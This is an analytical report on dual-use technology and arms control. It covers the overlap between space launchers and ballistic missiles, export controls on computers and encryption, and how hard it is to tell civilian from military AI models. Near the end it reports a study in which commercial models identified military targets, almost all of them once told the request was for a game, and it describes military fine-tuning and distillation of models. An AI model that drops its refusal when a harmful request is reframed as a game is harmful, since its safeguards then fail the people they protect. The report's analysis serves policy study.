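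Space launchers and ballistic missiles differ mostly in what happens before launch and after the engines stop. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 km.

| | Typical space launcher | Typical ICBM | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | A satellite that stays in space | A warhead with a heat shield, to survive re-entry | Crew capsules also have to survive re-entry |
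| Fuel | Liquid, loaded at the launch pad | Solid, or liquids that can stay in the tanks for years | The Soviet Proton launcher used storable liquids |
| Readiness | Days of preparation and a wait for good weather | Launch at short notice in most weather | The R-7 missile took hours to prepare |
| Base | A well-known site with towers and fuel lines | A hardened silo, a submarine or a lorry | Russia has launched satellites from old missile silos |
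| Path | Levels off and keeps accelerating | Climbs above 1,000 km and falls back | A launcher that fails also falls back |

A hardened missile site can cost more than the missile it holds. Vaynman and Volpe put the price of an American Titan II missile at $20.7 million in 2022 dollars and that of each hardened site at $78 million. A country that has only a space launcher has therefore not yet paid for much of what makes an ICBM force useful in war.

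### How close the speeds are

A rocket can reach the same target by a high path or a low one. Convair (1958), the company that built the Atlas missile, simplified the calculation by assuming that the Earth is a perfect sphere with no air or rotation, and that the missile gets all its speed at the start. Under these assumptions, the path that needs the least energy requires a speed $v$ given by

$$v^2 = \frac{GM}{R}\cdot\frac{2s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \sin\frac{d}{2R}.$$

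Here $d$ is the distance along the ground, $R$ is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and $GM$ measures the strength of its gravity (398,600 km³/s²). The speed for a circular orbit just above the surface is $\sqrt{GM/R}$, or 7.9 km/s. For a flight of 10,000 km, roughly the distance from Tehran to New York, $s$ is 0.707, so

$$v = 7.91 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.707}{1.707}} \approx 7.2 \text{ km/s}.$$

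| Flight | Speed when the engines stop | Share of orbital speed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1.7 km/s | 21 percent |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | 38 percent |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | 77 percent |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 91 percent |
| Low orbit | 7.9 km/s | 100 percent |

Real rockets of both kinds need extra fuel to overcome gravity and air resistance on the way up, but the comparison still holds. A short-range missile is far too slow to reach orbit, while an ICBM is almost fast enough.

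The remaining 0.7 km/s still reduces the payload a lot. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, a rocket can bring only $e^{-0.7/3}$, or about 79 percent, as much mass to orbital speed as it can send 10,000 km. If it can send a 500 kg empty last stage and a 1,000 kg warhead that far, it can bring about 1,180 kg to orbital speed. The empty stage makes up 500 kg of that, which leaves about 680 kg for a satellite.

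The same calculation shows why launching a small satellite is weak evidence that a rocket could serve as an ICBM. A rocket that puts a 50 kg satellite and its own 100 kg empty last stage into orbit could send only about 90 kg of payload 10,000 km, far too little for a nuclear warhead. Without its last stage, the rocket could carry something heavier, but over a shorter distance.

### The failed freeze of 1964

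The United States also began its space programme with missiles. It launched its first satellite on a version of the Redstone missile and its first astronauts to reach orbit on modified Atlas ICBMs. The last descendant of its Thor missile, the Delta II, flew until 2018.

On 5 December 1962, American intelligence agencies completed what was apparently their first estimate devoted solely to the Soviet space programme (Richelson 2015, *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*). Spy satellites had helped them identify the main Soviet launch facilities, but the agencies could not separate the space programme from the missile programme because both had "used the same boosters and launching facilities" (estimate quoted in Vaynman and Volpe).

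In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of American and Soviet long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. Each country could build as many space launchers as it liked, but it would have to declare the factories that made them, announce its production plans and explain what each rocket was for. It would also have to give notice of every launch and let inspectors see the rocket beforehand. Without these checks, a government could stockpile space launchers and later turn them into missiles.

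The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. Vaynman and Volpe blame the failure largely on the similarity between space launchers and missiles, but they also give other reasons. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. American officials also privately doubted their own proposal because inspectors might learn secrets about American warheads, a concern that did not depend on the similarity between the rockets.

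### How the superpowers' rockets grew apart

According to the *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, the Soviet Union used military rockets with extra upper stages for all its major space activities until mid-1965, when its missions began to need a larger rocket. The analysts thought that the rocket now known as Proton was the first Soviet rocket designed only for space, although its designers might originally have intended it to carry a 100-megaton bomb as well.

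A rocket that stands on an open pad for hours while crews fuel it is an easy target, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved their ICBMs into hardened silos. The Soviet Union retired the R-7 as a missile in 1968 but kept using its descendants to launch satellites and cosmonauts. These launchers were still similar to the R-7 missile, but they could no longer be confused with a deployed R-7 force because none existed.

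The change was not complete by 1970. The CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) described a new launcher, the SL-11, which was based on the SS-9 ICBM, used storable fuel and could fly from silos. CIA analysts thought it might become the main Soviet launcher of the 1970s, which would have left the two programmes about as entangled as before. The Soviet Union instead continued to launch most of its satellites on other rockets.

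American agencies completed another estimate on 1 July 1971. Vaynman and Volpe read it as evidence that analysts could by then easily tell Soviet ICBMs from space launchers. The analysts pointed to the separate rockets and launch facilities that the Soviet Union had needed for more complicated missions.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of ICBM silos and limited missile submarines, both of which satellites could count. The United States had stopped demanding inspections, and neither SALT I nor SALT II, which followed in 1979, restricted rockets built for space. The 1991 START treaty included inspections, but inspectors didn't need access to civilian rocket factories. Old ICBMs could also launch satellites, so the treaty limited each side to five sites for such launches unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

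Vaynman and Volpe argue that the dual-use problem went away because space launchers and ballistic missiles became more different, not because spy satellites improved. The two causes are hard to separate, since a country could tell a silo from a launch pad only if it could photograph both, and by the 1970s the United States had years of practice at doing so. SALT I also made the task easier by limiting silos, so nobody had to decide whether a rocket in a factory was a missile or a space launcher.

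### India's route from launcher to missile

India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, put a 35 kg satellite into orbit in July 1980. Two years later its project director, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, moved to India's defence research organisation to lead its missile programme. In May 1989 India first flew the Agni, a ballistic missile that used the SLV-3's solid-fuel first stage. The second stage came from a short-range missile, and engineers had to develop a new heat shield for re-entry.

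Vaynman and Volpe rate all long-range rockets since 1970 as easy to distinguish, based mainly on evidence from the United States and the Soviet Union. They mention only in a footnote that India and Israel both used solid-fuel motors from their space programmes to advance their missiles. In other accounts, Israel's technology moved from missile to launcher instead.

War on the Rocks' *No, Iran Does Not Have an ICBM Program* makes the stronger claim that no country has ever converted a satellite launcher into a long-range missile. India's Agni does not quite contradict this, because it reused only one stage of the SLV-3 launcher and its first version fell far short of intercontinental range. But that distinction would do little to reassure a neighbour worried about medium-range missiles. The SLV-3 gave India a tested motor and experienced engineers years before it had a missile that others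 could observe.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea put satellites into orbit in 2012 and 2016 with the Unha, a rocket it launched from fixed pads. Many foreign officials feared that it would become North Korea's first ICBM. Instead, in July 2017 North Korea tested the Hwasong-14, a different rocket that travels on a large military lorry. It flew almost straight up to about 2,800 km and came down in the Sea of Japan. A rocket on that path cannot put anything into orbit, so this was clearly a missile test.

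Iran has two space programmes that look quite different. The civilian one uses the Simorgh, a large liquid-fuelled rocket that takes a long time to prepare on a fixed pad, where an enemy could easily destroy it. According to War on the Rocks, its engines are also poorly suited to a missile's higher path. A launcher's upper stage can push gently for a long time as the rocket levels off, but a missile needs to gain speed quickly.

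The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, run the other programme. In 2020 they used a mobile launcher to send up a satellite on the Qased, a rocket with a solid-fuel second stage. Both features would be useful for a missile. In The National, Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), warned about the programme and called for an urgent deal on satellite launches.

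Specialists disagree about the aim of Iran's space programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Ballistic Missile and Space Launch Programs* calls the programme "genuine and ambitious" but notes that many think it could hide work on an ICBM. IISS (2024) goes further and says Iran and Israel have pursued longer-range missiles under the guise of space launchers. In 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Iran's launchers "likely shorten the timeline" to an ICBM, according to Army Recognition's *Is the US right to see an intercontinental ballistic missile threat*.

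Iran's launches can shorten that timeline even if it never turns the Simorgh into a weapon, because each one gives engineers practice with staging and guidance. Iran would still have to build a warhead that survives re-entry and a missile force that can withstand an attack. War on the Rocks concedes that space programmes can help with missiles but says the help has never been decisive.

Outsiders can judge a mature missile force by its silos, lorries, crews and exercises. A new programme has none of these, so outsiders must rely on a few flights and pictures of a launch site. An open launch pad alone does not show that a programme is peaceful, because the first ICBMs also stood on open pads and needed hours of fuelling. A pad is better evidence of peaceful use now than in 1960, because satellites would make a missile that has to be fuelled for hours in the open very easy to find and destroy.

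### An export limit based on range and payload

In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to restrict missile exports. It now has 35 members. The strictest controls apply to any rocket that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much. Members promise a "strong presumption" against exporting such rockets, and they may never export factories for making them.

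The MTCR explicitly applies this threshold to both missiles and space launchers. A 300 km flight requires about a fifth of orbital speed, so almost any rocket that can launch a useful satellite is over the limit. Under the guidelines, the regime should not impede national space programmes as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Hardly any launcher could meet that condition if it were taken literally.

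In practice, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime decide what to allow partly by which country wants the technology. South Africa gave up its space launcher before joining in 1995, while Brazil joined the same year and kept its own. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and a Russian supplier over a sale of rocket engines. The engines burned liquid hydrogen, which makes a very poor missile fuel because it boils away so easily. Russia later agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology to make them.

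The Missile Technology Control Regime has no inspectors and does not limit what countries build for themselves. Members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, are expected to give notice of missile and space rocket launches, but North Korea and Iran have not joined.

### A ban on every North Korean launch

After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the UN Security Council demanded in resolution 1718 that it not launch another "ballistic missile". When North Korea fired a long-range rocket in April 2009, it said that the rocket carried a satellite, and Council members disagreed about whether the launch broke the resolution. That June, after a second nuclear test, the Council adopted resolution 1874, which covers satellite launches too because it forbids "any launch using ballistic missile technology".

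This wording makes the purpose of a launch irrelevant. Early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket within about a minute, and nobody has to decide whether it carries a weather satellite or a dummy warhead.

In February 2012 the United States announced a deal in which North Korea made a looser promise, to stop long-range missile launches in return for food aid. Two weeks later North Korea said it would launch a satellite, and insisted that the deal did not cover satellite launches. The United States disagreed and suspended the aid.

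A drawback of the stricter rule is that it bars North Korea from peaceful launches as well as military ones. North Korea rejects the rule and cites the right of all countries to explore space. South Korea faces no such ban and has launched satellites on its own rocket since 2022. The Council could impose the ban on a country it was already punishing, but few governments would accept it for themselves. The ban has also not stopped North Korea, which put a spy satellite into orbit in November 2023.

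### Two wordings for Iran

In Resolution 1929, from June 2010, the Security Council decided that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using ballistic missile technology. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, replaced this with a softer text that only "called upon" Iran to refrain from activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons.

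The changes weakened the rule in two ways. "Called upon" usually expresses a request rather than a legal order. "Designed to be" made the rule depend on what a rocket's makers intended rather than on what the rocket can do. Iran answered that it had no nuclear weapons and had designed none of its missiles to carry them.

Governments applied the two readings to Iran's launch of a Simorgh rocket in July 2017. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called the launch inconsistent with the resolution. They argued that a rocket that met the MTCR threshold for range and payload was inherently capable of delivering a nuclear weapon. Russia replied that the threshold was an export rule and did not show what Iran had designed the rocket to do.

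The softer restriction expired in October 2023. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the process for restoring the earlier UN sanctions, including resolution 1929, which returned a month later. Those three governments and the United States therefore regard the binding ban as in force again. Iran, Russia and China say the process was legally invalid and do not recognise the ban.

Even the restored text is narrower than the one for North Korea, because it ties the banned launches to missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. If the MTCR threshold is the test, this makes little difference for a rocket as large as the Simorgh, but it could matter for a much smaller one.

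Countries can also get satellites into orbit without building rockets. Iran has sent several up on Russian launchers, which gives its engineers no practice with long-range rockets. According to SpaceWatch.Global, Elleman proposed in 2018 that Iran accept limits on its missiles but be allowed to keep its space launchers under close monitoring, much as the United States had proposed for Soviet launchers in 1964.

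## General-purpose technologies and the record of international control

Builders of large rockets mostly want to launch satellites or warheads, so an outsider judging their intentions has two main possibilities to tell apart. Electricity has far too many uses for that, including in hospitals and tank factories. Economists call it a general-purpose technology because most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. People who doubt that states can agree on limits for AI often point out that no general-purpose technology has ever come under international control.

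### How a general-purpose technology spreads

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in a 1995 paper. They identified three features: many sectors use these technologies, the technologies have great scope for improvement, and users must make inventions of their own to get the full benefit. For example, a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

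A simplified version of the theory shows how the core technology and its users drive each other. Let $z$ be the quality of the core technology and $T$ the amount of inventing that one sector does in order to use it. Suppose the sector earns $zT$ and its inventing costs $T^2/2$. It does best by choosing $T = z$, which leaves a profit of $z^2/2$. If the core technology becomes twice as good, the sector invents twice as much and makes four times the profit. If the makers of the core technology collect a share $s$ of the profits of $n$ such sectors, they receive

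$$s\,n\,\frac{z^2}{2}.$$

Each new sector therefore gives the makers more reason to improve the technology, and every other sector benefits too.

If the armed forces were one of 50 equal sectors using the technology, a treaty that stopped them from using it would remove only 2 percent of the makers' reward for improving it. The makers would keep improving it for civilian users, and an army that broke the treaty ten years later would get ten years of improvements at once.

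Economists disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use a broad definition. An earlier book by the same three economists lists 24, including the domestication of plants, railways, aeroplanes, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Others accept only steam, electricity and perhaps information technology. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful, and cites the felt-tipped pen as an invention with general uses but little importance. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has many close substitutes, while nothing could replace electricity in a computer.

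### Does AI qualify?

AI clearly has the range of uses and the scope for improvement expected of a general-purpose technology. *The GPT Dilemma* reports that developers doubled the compute used to train leading models about every ten months between 2015 and 2022. It also cites a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated that AI models could greatly speed up about 15 percent of the tasks in the economy on their own, and that applications built on them could help with around half. The rest of that half would depend on software that other people had yet to write, much as JD.com had to build its own planning assistant around language models. These are estimates of potential, because the researchers rated written descriptions of tasks and did not watch anyone work.

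AI least easily passes the test of having no close substitutes, since people can still do much of the writing and planning that companies now give to models. Deciding when a technology becomes general-purpose is also a matter of judgement. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but see no single date when it became one.

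In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) thought that others had been too quick to call AI a general-purpose technology. They proposed calling it a large technical system, a term historians use for networks of interdependent parts such as a power grid. They wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and people have found many more uses for AI since. But a technology can be both general-purpose and a large technical system, as electricity is, and a government can find a grid's power stations even though people use electricity everywhere.

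### What electricity did for armed forces

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces how electricity changed war. Many people at the time expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. But Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did much to bring electricity into the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

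Electricity instead helped armed forces through many smaller improvements. French troops used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870. By 1914, about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could each fire their guns together from a central position. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines and broke German codes.

Factories were just as important. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Electricity was only one reason aircraft production grew, since the government was also paying for the aircraft.

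These changes took decades. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to make full use of it, partly because captains did not want to take orders from the shore. But the delay depends on which uses one counts. The Prussian army used the telegraph to mobilise quickly in 1870, before electric motors were common in factories. At the other extreme, Ding and Dafoe date the US Army's adoption of electrically fired guns to the miniguns of the Vietnam War, which have little in common with a battleship's gunnery system.

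Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too slow, at least for office work, because the Pentagon can give its staff a chatbot without rewiring buildings, as electrification required.

A treaty limiting military electricity would have been very hard to write. If Britain and Germany had tried in 1913, they could have counted the generators on warships, but they would also have had to decide what to do about a city power station that supplied trams, houses and an engineering works. The power station would have looked the same whether the works made bicycles or shells. In a survey of the American war effort, many leading electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95 percent of their plants had supported government needs, though few of those plants would have looked military before the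 war.

A treaty that left civilian industry alone would also have left Britain with most of its military lead. Before 1914 Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, but its armed forces were far behind in electrical communications. The Russian army had bought equipment, trained scientists and tried to create a domestic industry, yet it still depended on foreign suppliers for essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could listen to Russian marching orders. Ding and Dafoe conclude that an army needs a strong civilian industry behind it to make full use of a general-purpose technology.

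### What counts as international control

States have signed binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, finds weaker international control of information technologies, with only informal cooperation on the internet and radio and no international limits on automation, which armed forces have used since the Second World War. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, want AI rules to follow the example of standards bodies. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere.

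"International control" can mean several quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What governments agree to do | Example | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | Cap or give up something of their own | The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 | Everything the treaty does not list |
| Common standards | Use a technology in compatible ways | International rules on radio frequencies | Most military use |
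| Export denial | Refuse to sell something to certain countries | Western controls on computers in the Cold War | The suppliers' own use |

Radio has had common standards for more than a century. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which governments founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraphs, now manages how countries share radio frequencies. Its radio regulations are a binding treaty, but they do little to restrain armed forces because the ITU's constitution lets members keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". The Chicago Convention on civil aviation makes a similar exception for military aircraft.

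The Treaty of Versailles briefly limited one electrical technology, radio. For three months, Article 197 barred Germany's high-power radio stations at Nauen, Hanover and Berlin from sending military, naval or political messages without Allied consent. They could still send commercial messages under Allied supervision, but Germany could not build any more such stations during that time. The article separated civilian from military uses of radio, but the victors imposed it on a defeated country, and it covered only a few large stations whose messages the Allies could check.

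Whether the claim that states have never limited a general-purpose technology is true also depends on which list of these technologies one uses. The list of 24 includes aeroplanes and iron steamships, and treaties have limited combat aircraft and battleships. The claim is better supported for the core technologies themselves, since those treaties did not restrict airliners or cargo ships, and for the short list of steam, electricity and information technology.

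### Western limits on computers

Computers are the best test of export denial. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal group that agreed on what its members would not sell to communist countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that the same kind of computer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. Governments therefore set limits on the speed of exported computers.

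CoCom loosened its rules in 1990 and introduced a shorter list in September 1991. The new list used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as its measure of computer performance. CoCom closed in March 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over each other's sales. The United States kept its own thresholds for Russia, China and other countries that it considered risky.

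| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 | CoCom's basic limit for computers |
| 1993 | 195 | The American definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | American sales to countries such as Russia and China |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 | The same |
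| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same, for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, counts seven increases since 1993 in the speed threshold for controlling computer exports. Together they raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, doubling it about every ten months. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), at least four times the minimum speed that defined a supercomputer in 1994.

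Between 1996 and 2000 the United States also tried to separate military buyers from civilian ones. It let companies sell faster computers to civilian customers than to military ones without a licence, and left the companies to find out who their customers were. In 1997, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before such sales, and in 2000 the government dropped the separate speed thresholds for civilian and military buyers.

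Buyers could also link several permitted computers to get more speed than the threshold allowed, a practice called clustering. GAO's *Export Controls* criticised the two increases of 2000 for ignoring this. The State Department thought clustering made fast computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine.

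The government never showed that technical progress had made the controls impossible. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 changes lacked evidence that fast computers were uncontrollable. The White House justified the 2002 increase by saying that ten companies would soon sell computers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. The government had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. GAO also noted that some of the countries affected had struggled to build such machines themselves.

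These audits show that the government gave poor reasons for raising the thresholds when it did, but not that it could have kept the old ones much longer. By 2004, keeping them would have meant controlling ordinary office computers. In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new measure and removed the special section on high-performance computers from its export rules (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006).

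Even when these controls worked, they did not limit the technology as an arms treaty would. The United States kept using the fastest computers it could build to design nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never agreed to give up such computers. Current American controls on AI chips likewise restrict other countries' access without any agreement to limit military use.

### Controls on encryption

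Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States classed encryption products as munitions because foreign armies and spies could use them to hide their messages from American intelligence. By the 1990s, banks and online shops also needed encryption.

The export rules used key length as a threshold. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

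| Date | What exporters could sell |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with certain 40-bit ciphers, after a quick review |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, if the company planned a way for officials to recover the keys |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without that condition |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a review, except to a few embargoed countries |

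The Wassenaar Arrangement's members also loosened their controls on encryption. In December 1998 they stopped controlling encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

The low thresholds soon offered little protection to users. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second, and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes

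$$\frac{2^{40}}{9 \times 10^{10}} \approx 12 \text{ seconds}.$$

A 128-bit key would take more than $10^{20}$ years to break. American companies had to sell foreigners weak encryption while competitors abroad could offer strong encryption. In 2015, long after the rules changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Software was much harder to stop at a border than a supercomputer. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. RAND treats encryption as one of four precedents for governing AI and stresses the difference between physical and non-physical assets. Published model weights would be as hard to recall as PGP.

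Encryption is also a weaker precedent for AI because it is not on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies, and because civilian users gain most of its benefits only if it is strong. A bank could not protect its customers with encryption weak enough for spies to break. By contrast, a government could in principle let foreign companies use AI without giving them the most capable models.

### Why steam and electricity had no treaties

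Vaynman and Volpe argue that states may have had little reason to want treaties on general-purpose technologies, though both accept that the technology itself may have contributed to the lack of them. The argument from history instead treats that lack as evidence that such treaties are impossible.

The agenda that Russia proposed for the 1899 Hague peace conference supports their view. It included limits on new guns, explosives and submarines, but none on steam or electricity. A country that gave up military uses of electricity would have lost its telegraphs and searchlights without making its rival's guns any less deadly.

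Computers fit this explanation less well, because Western governments saw enough military value in them to restrict exports for decades. But the United States was far ahead, so it had more to gain from denying computers to the Soviet Union than from a treaty that limited both countries. A lack of treaties can therefore also mean that the leading country preferred to keep its lead.

The record's relevance to AI depends on which explanation is right. If treaties failed to appear because nobody could separate military from civilian use, AI has the same problem, and perhaps a worse one because its software is easy to copy. If they failed to appear because states had little to gain from them, the record is much less relevant to AI. Some governments and researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help people make biological weapons, whereas few people in 1900 had comparable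 fears about power stations. Those governments and researchers would want limits even on civilian models.

States have made too few serious attempts at control to show which of these explanations is right. But the cases of computers and encryption are evidence against the optimistic view that control will hold if powerful governments badly want it and have most of the leading suppliers on their side. Governments met both conditions in these cases, yet they kept raising the thresholds above which controls applied.

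### Banning one use

States can ban one harmful use of a general-purpose technology without restricting its other uses. Domestic regulators often work this way. CEPA, a think tank, points out that governments dealt with specific problems caused by steam engines rather than broadly controlling steam. In 1852, for example, the United States required pressure tests and inspections for passenger steamboats after a series of deadly boiler explosions.

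Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology because shops, hospitals and astronomers all use them. In 1995, when a Chinese company was already advertising a laser weapon that could damage eyesight, governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol does not restrict the lasers in supermarket scanners or operating theatres.

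The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and it requires little of most armed forces, since few had bought such weapons. It also lets them keep the military lasers they value most. Range-finders and the lasers that guide bombs remain legal, even though their beams can injure eyes, because they are not designed to blind people.

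## A frontier AI model from training to use

The protocol on blinding lasers covers only weapons designed to blind people, whereas an army can use a language model that nobody designed for war. But a model goes through several stages between training and military use, and an outside observer could learn more about its purpose at some stages than at others.

Alan Hickey of OpenAI rated these stages in *The GPT Dilemma*. Vaynman and Volpe give each technology one grade for distinguishability, but Hickey thought AI's grade depends on which stage the observer looks at. His ratings are one person's judgement from July 2024, when armed forces were just starting to try language models.

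| Stage | Part | How easily an observer could tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium |
| Trained model | General ability and specialist knowledge | Falls as models improve |
| System | Software | Medium |
| System | Information available to observers | Medium |
| System | Hardware | High |
| Deployment | Degree of specialisation | Rises if civilian and military versions grow apart |
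| Deployment | Spillover | Falls if civilian progress carries over to armed forces |

Hardware here means the equipment that a model works with, such as a missile launcher, and not the chips that run it.

### Data, algorithms and compute

A company that trains a model for schools and offices uses a large part of the public internet, which includes military manuals. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) downloaded 8,119 documents from public websites of the American armed forces and defence department. An inspector who found a field manual in the training data would therefore learn almost nothing about the developer's plans. The inspector would learn even less from the algorithms. The general methods are public and serve any purpose, and the details are trade secrets that would expose much of the company's business but very little about its customers.

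Hickey suggests that observers could recognise a large training run by its heat and its use of power and water, but they could not tell from these signs who will use the model. He expects the chips themselves to help a little in telling military from civilian use, because military equipment in the field needs sturdy and reliable chips more than fast ones. That difference might identify a chip inside a missile, but not the chips used by weapons researchers or intelligence analysts, who can use the same data-centre chips as a bank. Controls on chips therefore tend to restrict both civilian and military users.

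### Why general models are harder to tell apart

Hickey illustrates the value of narrow systems with Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop only short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009, he writes, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it because it would do little against Russian missiles. The plan also replaced interceptors in Poland that Russia had opposed, which gave Putin another reason to welcome it. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile might also predict the path of a long-range one, so other countries would find it less reassuring, even though the interceptor would still lack the range to hit a long-range missile.

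Many useful skills are not specific to any sector. Military strategy requires knowledge of war, but it also requires long-term planning and an awareness of rivals, which companies pay developers to improve. Developers also cannot reliably predict which specific skills their next model will have. Armed forces usually test their models in secret, so foreign governments have to guess what those models can do.

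Commercial models already have some military skills. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports on tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. About half of the commercial models identified targets as soon as they were asked, and almost all did so when the testers said the request was for a game. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model's weights lack the ability, though a model that answers may still be wrong.

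Hickey proposed a ratio to measure how much civilian progress helps armed forces. If an advance raises civilian capability by $x$ percent and military capability by $y$ percent, the ratio is $y/x$, and a value near 1 means the two are closely tied. In 2024 he thought the ratio was low because models were too unreliable for most military work and armed forces would have to test them and retrain staff.

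Park and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GPT-5, which is much stronger. GPT-5's average score was 30 percent higher on six general tests and 31 percent higher on written answers to military questions. On multiple-choice military questions, its lead was about 60 percent as large as on the general tests. These figures don't measure performance in combat, and GPT-5 had helped to select the questions, which may have favoured it. But they suggest that a model that is better at general tasks also does better on military questions, even if nobody trained it for them.

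### Fine-tuning in three days

Hickey expected cheap fine-tuning to make it easy to convert civilian models to military use. Several teams have since done this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The adapted models include gpt-oss-20b and a French model, Mistral-7B. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) reports that the adapted Mistral-7B gained defence knowledge and did about as well as before, or better, on general tasks.

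Park's team, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with the basic version of Qwen3-8B. They first trained it on about 107 million tokens, or word fragments, of military documents, with some general text to stop it forgetting other things. They then added general examples and 255,000 military questions and answers written by another model. Finally, they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. It scored 86 percent on multiple-choice military questions, compared with 77 percent for Alibaba's own finished version, and averaged about 1 point higher on general tests.

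The training took about 73 hours on two or three chips, or 166 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 such chips could supply that in one minute. The figure excludes data preparation and any failed attempts, but even several times as much computing would be hard to notice. According to CFG, several American universities each have 100 to 300 advanced AI chips for research.

An inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the original training data, as Hickey points out, but only if the developer handed it over. Funding records can also help, though the sources may be mixed. Hanwha paid for 96 percent of the South Korean project, and 1 percent came from a sports and tourism research programme. The team plans to release the model for research only and says it does not intend the model for real operations. Users would have the same weights whether or not they obeyed those terms.

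Armed forces can also benefit from a model whose weights they never obtain, through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in one Chinese military unit asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. OpenAI could in principle have seen the requests, but ordinary programmers also ask for summaries of code. It could not have monitored the finished model, because the researchers designed it to run entirely inside military networks.

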